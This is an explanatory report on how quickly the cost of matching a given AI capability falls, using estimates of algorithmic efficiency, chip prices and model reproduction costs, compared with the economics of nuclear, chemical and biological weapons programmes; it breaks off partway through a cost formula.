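# How fast the cost of a fixed AI capability falls, compared with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

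## What "the cost of a fixed capability" means

The cost of a fixed AI capability is the money needed, on a given date, to get a set level of performance from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a score of 75% on a particular science exam or a certain strength at chess. The world's best AI system costs more to build each year, but matching the performance of last year's best costs less. This falling cost interests governments as well as buyers because some AI capabilities could help people do serious harm. Governments have long tried to limit who can get nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the expense and difficulty of making them have helped. How much expense will limit access to dangerous AI capabilities depends on how fast their cost falls.

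Training costs for leading models are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that costs had grown by a factor of two to three a year over the previous eight years, and expected the largest models to cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

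*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) illustrates the falling cost with a program that sorts photographs into categories. Training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost of training language models also fell. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

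Both things can be true because the leading developers use better chips and methods to advance the frontier (the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date) rather than to save money. They also raise their budgets.

### Training, inference and weights

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. To train a language model, a developer has it predict what comes next in huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each error to improve later predictions. The trained model's abilities are stored in its weights. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the whole training run. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Pilz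 and colleagues give its reported cost as up to $100 million.

Running the finished model is called inference, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as applying what the model learnt in training to a new input. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every customer, whereas inference costs money each time someone asks a question. Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often need more steps, which makes inference more expensive. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and someone who has the file needs only the computers to run it, without paying for training.

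### Being first, catching up and using

People who talk about AI getting cheaper may have any of three costs in mind, and the three can differ by orders of magnitude.

The cost of being first is what a developer spends to reach a capability level that nobody has reached before. It includes the final training run, failed experiments, salaries and data collection. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else.

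Catch-up cost is what a later developer pays to train its own model to a level that already exists. By then, better chips and methods are available. The later developer also knows that the goal is reachable, so it takes less of a risk. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, argue that falling costs spread capabilities even when the leading developers keep their models to themselves.

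The cost of use is what someone pays to run a model that someone else trained, usually through an application programming interface (API), a service that passes the customer's request to a model on the developer's machines. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's o3 did it for about $0.30 a question in early 2025. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

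People can sometimes use a model without paying its developer. Some developers publish their model's weights, so anyone can download and run it (an open-weight model), and a thief might copy weights that a developer meant to keep private. Pilz and colleagues stress that a developer can set conditions for customers who use its API but can't take back weights it has released.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, blurs the line between catching up with a model and using it. A post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the cost of training BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist, so taken alone it exaggerates the fall in catch-up cost. Some of the fall that researchers measure in catch-up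 cost probably also depends on stronger models that someone had already paid to train.

### The formula and the halving time

Pilz and colleagues break the cost of training into two conversions. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on hardware price-performance, or how many operations a dollar of chips buys. Operations then buy performance, at a rate that depends on algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a given capability needs with current methods and data. Now hold the performance fixed. If methods improve by a factor *a* each year, the capability needs 1/*a* as many operations a year later. If chips improve by a factor *h*, each operation costs 1/*h* as much. The savings multiply:

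cost after *t* years = starting cost / (*a* × *h*)^*t*

Suppose a training run costs $100 million, and each year methods improve by a factor of 3 (*a* = 3) and chips by a factor of 1.5 (*h* = 1.5, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.49 since 2023). The cost of matching the model then falls by a factor of 4.5 a year, to $22 million after one year, $4.9 million after two and $1.1 million after three.

A halving time, the time a cost takes to fall by half, is often easier to picture than a yearly factor. If the cost falls by a factor *f* each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln *f* months.

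| Yearly fall in cost | Halving time | What $100 million becomes after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | $44 million |
| 3× | 7.6 months | $11 million |
| 10× | 3.6 months | $1 million |
| 60× | 2.0 months | $28,000 |

In the ImageNet example, the cost falls about 3.8× a year, so it halves in a little over six months. Halving times can make large differences look small. Going from a 10× to a 60× annual fall shortens the halving time by only 1.6 months, but it makes the cost after two years 36 times lower.

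For the same reason, a modest disagreement about rates becomes a huge one about costs. The Epoch AI newsletter's best guess for *a* is 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. If *h* stays at 1.5, after three years the $100 million model costs $3.7 million at the bottom of that range and $237 at the top. The $237 figure isn't credible, because the formula holds only while both rates stay constant, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when the level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They measured the price of using models, and training costs may follow a different curve, but their finding is a reason not to extrapolate any early rate for long.

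The formula also covers only computing. Suppose the $100 million run needs a further $20 million of engineers and data, which never get cheaper. If the cost of computing falls 4.5× a year, then after three years the computing costs $1.1 million and the whole project $21 million. Computing is 91 times cheaper, but the capability is less than six times cheaper, because the inputs that didn't get cheaper now make up most of the cost.

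### The same costs for a weapon

The cost of a first weapons programme, such as the American Manhattan Project in the Second World War, includes finding out whether the weapon can work at all. A later programme starts with that knowledge, and sometimes with more, as when Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on its results. A state or group may also get a finished weapon from somebody else by purchase, gift or historical accident. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were left with nuclear warheads on their soil that they had not built as independent states. Moscow kept control over the warheads' use, and all three countries gave them up.

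The parallel is weakest for the finished product. A government that gives away a warhead has one fewer, whereas a developer that releases a model's weights keeps them while everyone who downloads them gets a copy. Weapons also have a unit cost, which is the cost of making one more once the factories exist. The nearest AI counterpart is the cost of inference, which is a fraction of a cent for easy tasks.

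Waiting a year also makes it easier for an AI developer to catch up, because better chips go on sale and better methods are published. A state that delays its nuclear weapons programme by a year still needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), which it can't buy on the open market.

### Price lists and secret budgets

How fast AI prices fall depends on what is measured. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and matched them to 4,605 test scores. Each model's own price, the measure statistical agencies use for software, fell by about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about 52% a year, halving roughly every 11 months. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length before they answer and so use more tokens (the fragments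 of text by which providers bill), which cancelled out the lower price per token.

Roodman and Bye find a much steeper fall, 13-fold a year. Part of the gap is probably because they track the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date, while Zhu's index covers the wider market.

Training costs are harder to determine than prices. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but, as Pilz and colleagues note, disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the compute, and errors in their estimates carry over into any rate of decline they calculate.

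For weapons, the only cost data are a handful of programme budgets, decades apart, and governments hid many of them. South Africa disclosed its nuclear weapons only in 1993, after dismantling them, and the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The totals that exist may or may not include the missiles, the power supply or the soldiers' pay, and no two programmes had quite the same aim. An analyst can fit a rate of decline to a series of thousands of prices and estimate its uncertainty, but a handful of budgets can show little more than that one programme seems to have cost less than another.

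### What a fair comparison needs

The capability has to be the same at both dates. For AI, using the same test score doesn't guarantee this, because test questions leak into training data and inflate later models' scores. When Zhu dropped the tests that showed signs of this contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, but the yearly rate of price change shifted by 0.49 log points, which is large relative to the main estimate of 0.73. Pilz and colleagues add that a model's real-world usefulness may jump while its measured performance rises only gradually, so a fixed score is an imperfect proxy for a fixed capability. With weapons, the equivalent error is to compare a first crude bomb with a missile force, or a flask of nerve agent with a stockpile that an army can use.

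The costs being compared must also be of the same kind. The cost of a catch-up training run should be compared with the cost of a later state's weapons programme, and the price of an AI answer with the price of a finished weapon. Comparing the 725-fold fall in the price of exam answers with the budget of the Manhattan Project would confuse what a customer pays with what the first developer spends. Even when prices are the right thing to compare, they may not reflect the seller's costs. A seller can charge a premium while it has no rivals, which Roodman and Bye suggest as a possible reason for the steep early falls, or sell at a loss to win customers. Sums from different decades also need adjusting for inflation.

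Finally, the total has to include every input that the capability requires. For a training run, that includes the engineers; for a nuclear programme, the fissile material; and for a biological weapon, more than the DNA. Some inputs, such as tacit knowledge, have no price. Tacit knowledge is the skill that people acquire through practice and through working together. Written instructions don't convey it, and a group that lacks it can spend a great deal and still fail. This matters for AI too when the capability is harmful. A high score on a biology exam is at most one input to a weapon, so the price of that score can fall 13-fold a year while the cost of the weapon hardly changes.

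## How much less computing a given AI result needs each year

Better methods probably reduce the cost of matching an existing AI model faster than better chips do. By most estimates, the training compute needed for a given result falls roughly threefold or more each year, compared with a 1.5-fold yearly gain from chips. The rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter collected estimates for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and their error bars range from 1.1× to 300× a year. Some of that spread is noise, but some comes from researchers measuring different things and calling them all algorithmic progress.

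### Two ways to measure it

The direct way to measure the decline is to pick a test score and find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date. Suppose the first model to score 50 on a test took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023, a second took 10²⁴ in 2024, and a third took 2 × 10²³ in 2025. The compute needed fell 50-fold in two years, or about 7-fold a year. Researchers plot the logarithm of the compute against the date, fit a straight line to the record-setting models, and calculate the yearly rate from its slope. They usually repeat this for several scores and average the slopes.

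This comes close to what a later developer wants to know, but it leaves out most of the data because few models set a record. Developers of the best models also tend to keep their training compute secret, so those models often can't be included either. As a result, a line may be fitted to only two or three points.

The other way is to fit a statistical model to every AI system in a dataset, not just the record-setters. Researchers commonly multiply each system's training compute by a factor that grows every year, *a*^*t*, and assume that performance depends only on the product, known as effective compute. The estimate is the value of *a* that best fits the data. This method works even if nobody has matched an old model's performance with less compute. But compute and methods improved over the same years, often at the same companies, so researchers can easily mistake the effect of one for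 the effect of the other.

The two methods can give different results even when both work well. Latecomers can train on a stronger model's outputs, so the compute needed to catch up can fall faster than techniques improve at the frontier.

### Estimates from 2× to 60× a year

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI directly measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, and found that it had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 15 months.

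Language models seem to have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8× reduction a year, or 22,000× over the period. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this rate with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× a year, and an estimate based on the prices of open models gave 3× after allowing for cheaper chips.

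The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ho's team assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false in the Epoch AI newsletter. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that correcting for this could lower the growth rate by up to a factor of nine. The 2024 estimate also covers only pretraining, and only up to 2023. It leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

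Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, returned to the direct method, using models from 2023 to 2025 and including post-training. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from an index that averages ten widely used tests, then fitted a line for each of a dozen score levels. The median slope was 16× a year. A weighted average came to 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×, meaning that the compute needed halves about every two months. The slopes varied widely, though. At one level the slope was about 30,000× a year, based on models released within seven months of each other, and at the next level up it was about 2×.

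One objection was that a few large, inefficient models drive the result. If Meta's Llama 3.1 405B or xAI's Grok 3 used far more compute than its score required, the next model to match it would make progress look faster than it was. Scher reran the analysis without those two, and the average fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The objection doesn't overturn the finding, but it is a good reason to prefer the median. Two other problems remain. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for popular tests, and many of them reason at length before they answer, which saves training compute but uses more compute per answer. Scher expected about 20× overall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

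Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with a different nuisance. Tests go out of date within a year or two, once the leading models get nearly everything right, so it is hard to follow one score for long. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Each model has a capability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*:

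score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

They then assumed that *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the training compute, *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

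Because *k* is in an exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 models alone give 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. When the team followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. The team left out distilled models, so neither estimate includes everything that helps a developer who starts later.

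Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter is that the training compute needed for a given result falls 10× a year, counting all of training, including post-training. As a check, Ho compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but does much better on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. This comparison gives a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year.

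| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6× (1× to 50×) | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The models with the best methods | 9× (3× to 40×) | 3.8 months |
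| Epoch AI newsletter, 2026 | All training, best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.6 months |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months |

Only Scher's row measures catch-up in language models directly, and it is also the least reliable. Based on the recent rows, a rate of around 10× a year seems reasonable, but 3× would not be very surprising.

### Why a bigger training run gains more

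GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, DeepSeek's methods should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but Ho points out that the two models' designs don't look very different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the older figure of 22,000×. The improvements they found in small models accounted for far less than that.

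The researchers began with a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They swapped out its modern components one at a time, such as the rule for adjusting the weights or the way the network keeps track of word order, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components saved less than 2×. All the changes together, including the transformer itself, saved 7.9× compared with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7×, so the improvements overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the experiments didn't cover, such as better data, brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

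Next they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. (The paper's revised text has 7.9 and 29 times.) Thirty times as much compute therefore roughly quadrupled the advantage. The smaller improvements since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

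They found a second change of this kind by calculation. A developer has to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed, with its Chinchilla model, that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. Following the older advice wastes little compute in a small run and much more in a large one.

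Finally, the team extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. At that size, the switch to transformers cuts the compute needed by 352×, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7×, and everything else the team counted by 2.6×. Together these give a reduction of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, which is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× they set out to explain. The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

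The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates five orders of magnitude past the data, and a small error in either slope becomes a large one over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the two big changes still made up most of the total, but the total may be well off. Few people have tried to optimize large LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The finding that the advantage grows with scale seems fairly solid, but the figure of 352× seems less reliable.

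This is mostly bad news for small actors. Gundlach's team estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have made training only 20× more efficient in a decade, less than the 32× gain they assume from better chips. Someone who trains small models therefore gets much less than the headline rate. They would also have trouble finding their own improvements, since a change that helps in a large run can look useless in a small test.

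These rates can also mislead anyone using them to predict how much computing a developer needs to catch up. The switch from LSTMs to transformers reduced the computing needed for any given capability once. Since then, the measured saving over LSTMs has kept growing only because developers have trained larger models, so a developer who is content with the old capability gains nothing more from it. Gundlach's team show the effect with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. A series of ever larger models of this type improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×.

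On this account, the compute needed for a fixed result should fall in occasional steps. But Scher's lines fall steeply between 2023 and 2025, when nearly every leading language model was already a transformer, so something other than the switch to transformers must have been reducing the compute needed.

### Better data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that algorithmic progress has come mainly from better training data. Early language models learned from web pages that had barely been cleaned. Developers now filter the text heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add synthetic text, which other models write to help the new model do well at particular tasks. Developers also spend a great deal on training data. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, a company that supplies it, has had revenue of over $1 billion.

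Patel and Han (2026) compared the two explanations by experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They tested the change from the GPT-2 model recipe to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and the change in training data from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText is a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb contains text from scrapes of the whole web, selected by a classifier trained to pick out the text that improves models most. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by 12×, and the newer model recipe cut it by 3.7×. If the two savings multiply, they total 44× in about six years, or 1.9× a year. That is well short of 10× a year, but the estimate leaves out post-training and comes from fairly small runs.

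Other evidence on data is weaker. Gundlach's team ran no data experiments, but they cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets came within a factor of three of each other. The researchers who ran that comparison claimed a 10× gain for their own new dataset. Ho finds that data better explains the most recent progress, because capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Millidge, however, saw signs in 2025 that methods themselves were starting to contribute more, such as DeepSeek's redesign of part of the transformer and a new optimiser called Muon.

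If data is the main cause, small actors are better off than Gundlach's results suggest. Patel and Han got their 12× in a run that is tiny by current standards, and anyone can download an open dataset without hiring the engineers who built it. But the leading companies don't share their own data, and writing good synthetic text requires a strong model. Data aimed at particular tasks can also raise a test score more than the ability the test is meant to measure. Part of the fall that Scher measured may therefore apply only to reaching a given score, and not to gaining the ability.

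### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about how pretraining was going inside the leading companies. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's pretraining loss for its models back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a common measure when they set safety limits.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a language model's loss. If the test text reads "I really like chocolate", the model is given "I really like", and the loss on the next token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The model's overall loss is the average over every token in the test text. OpenAI's test text was code from its own codebase that it had held back from training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according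 to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. This means GPT-4 assigned the correct next token a probability of about 40% (geometric mean), and the newer models assign it more than 45%.

Most of the improvement is recent. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

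*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI's recent sevenfold speedup came from applying a backlog of research and unused computing power, rather than from methods now improving seven times as fast. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and once it fixed its problems, it could use both within a few months. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the slow and fast periods should be averaged together. Over the four years since GPT-3.5, METR's two slopes average to a fall of about 0.05 a year, roughly double the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one.

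gw doesn't claim to have proved this, only that it is the explanation to beat. That seems right, because it fits the timing and needs no new source of progress. A few more models on the same steep line would count against it, since a backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that, but notes that the test text was small and that OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

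Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't show how fast the compute needed to catch up is falling. OpenAI's series follows its best model at each date, whereas catch-up depends on the least compute that reaches a fixed loss. OpenAI also gave no training compute with the figures, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without the compute data, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

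Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who gave the 2020 advice and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on 4 December, when he published Anthropic's own loss curve. The loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code or solving science problems and gets a reward for success. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

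Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress pretraining loss misses, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same pretraining loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. About half of the progress (35% to 75%) therefore did not show up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. If it holds even roughly, estimates based on loss, including those from Gundlach's team, understate how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability in a finished model has been falling.

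In the 2026 figures, loss broke from its trend, but the broad capability indexes did not. METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### A 50-fold gap between two developers

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), from the small company Magic, reported matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. ("Base" means the model as it stands after pretraining.) DeepSeek's run took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Magic's nearest run took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $0.5 million in computing. The saving varied with the text used for the comparison: 21× on mathematics papers, 48× on private code and 127× on worked solutions to mathematics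 problems.

This is a gap between two developers' recipes, so it can't be turned into a yearly rate. It does show that the 2024 estimate's assumption of equal methods can be badly wrong. It also means that when a model matches one that used more computing, part of the saving may reflect computing that the other model's developer wasted. Critics raised the same worry about Grok 3 in Scher's data.

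Magic matched the models by loss, which doesn't fully measure capability. After a short round of reinforcement learning, its $0.5 million model solved 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The finished DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had presumably had far more reinforcement learning, solved 65%. A Magic model from a run ten times larger, at about $4 million, solved 72%. On this test, Magic therefore overtook DeepSeek with about six times less pretraining compute, compared with 50 times less when the models were matched by loss.

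Before the run that matched DeepSeek, Magic did three other large runs, which together used about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 40 times as much compute. To test each proposed change, Magic trained three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute. It found that many ideas that improve tiny models do nothing for large ones, as Gundlach's results would suggest, so a group with enough compute for only one run can't do this kind of research. Magic says that its gains came from tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, but it hasn't published a recipe that others could follow.

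A group that did learn the recipe would be much better off. At Magic's prices, 10¹⁶ FLOP costs about three cents, and $5,000 buys more than 10²¹. Even a very small budget now buys runs thousands of times larger than those in which Gundlach's team measured the advantage of transformers. Most of the gain is already available at that size, if their extrapolation is even roughly right. Small actors today are probably held back more by not knowing the best methods than by the size of their training runs.

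## What the computing costs: chips, training runs and whole projects

Better chips make each operation cheaper. One published rate of improvement for chips, 1.3× a year, matches an older Epoch AI series on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. In that series, computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It rose slightly faster, about 1.4× a year, for GPUs meant for machine learning.

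Epoch AI's latest figure is higher. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The average over a longer period is about the same. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, so performance per dollar rose roughly 50% a year.

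These speeds come from specification sheets, and real training runs reach only a fraction of them. The price also depends on who is buying. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturers, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit margin. Customers who rent TPUs from Google also pay a margin.

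### Rents rose in 2026

Epoch AI's series covers chip purchases and stops at the end of 2025. Many smaller developers rent their chips instead, and rents rose for most of 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since.

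Demand for AI agents and a shortage of memory were two causes. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their memory costs had risen, and some operators then delayed or dropped new data centres, which made chips scarcer still.

Rents continued to rise into the autumn. Figures from the data firm Silicon Data, reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, show that spot rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 28% between May and November, while one-year contract rents rose 22%. The exact rent is less certain because measures differ. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in actual deals and $3.53 in the median advertisement.

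Contract rents for the newest chips, the B300 and GB300, then fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply, since several large projects are about to offer chips on short contracts. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out computing and hires it, replied that rents were still rising steeply for big clusters with fast networks, and that the falls were mostly in clusters of under 5,000 GPUs with slower connections. If he is right, the lower rents mainly help people with modest projects, who are also the most likely to be copying an old capability.

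Rising chip rents slow the fall in the cost of a fixed capability but probably don't stop it. Suppose methods improve 3× in a year. If chips also get 1.3× cheaper, the cost of a run falls by a factor of 3.9, halving about every six months. If chip rents instead rise 40%, the cost still falls by a factor of 2.1, halving about every eleven months.

### GPT-2 for $73

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, is a good test case because its training is easy to price and people still compete to reproduce it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs a small open training project called nanochat, calculates that the original training cost about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour (quoted in Willison, 2026). In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, which cost about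 $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 each year.

By early March, contributors had cut the training time to 2.02 hours, which would cost about $48 at the same rental rate. Most of that saving came from switching to a different training dataset. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy attributes the whole fall in cost to better chips, software, algorithms and data, and suggests that 600× is an underestimate because further savings are possible.

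If chips improved by 1.3× to 1.5× a year over the period, everything else improved by 1.7× to 1.9× a year. That is close to the 1.9× that Patel and Han measured in their small runs, and far below the 10× in Epoch AI's newsletter. It fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that better methods save proportionally less in small runs than in large ones.

### From $100 million to half a million

The baseline for GPT-4 is its reported cost of up to $100 million. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which did at least as well as the original GPT-4 on common tests. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* lists a claim by another Chinese company, 01.AI, that it trained a GPT-4 equivalent for about $3 million. Because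 this is a company's claim reported second-hand, it deserves less weight than a count of chip-hours.

In September 2026, Magic spent about $0.5 million on the run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a later and stronger model than V3.

| Model | Date | Computing for the final run | Average yearly fall since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $43,000 | |
| nanochat's match for GPT-2 | January 2026 | $73 | 2.5× |
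| GPT-4 | March 2023 | up to $100 million | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | $5.6 million | 5× |
| Magic's model | September 2026 | $0.5 million | 4.6× |

The last row is a rough guide at best. Magic's model is probably more capable than GPT-4, so matching GPT-4 might cost less. On the other hand, the $0.5 million covers only pretraining, and $100 million is the high end of what GPT-4 may have cost. A fall of about 5× a year seems a fair reading of the three figures, though it could easily be off by a factor of two.

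Most of these dollar figures are calculations and not bills. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out the usual conversion:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

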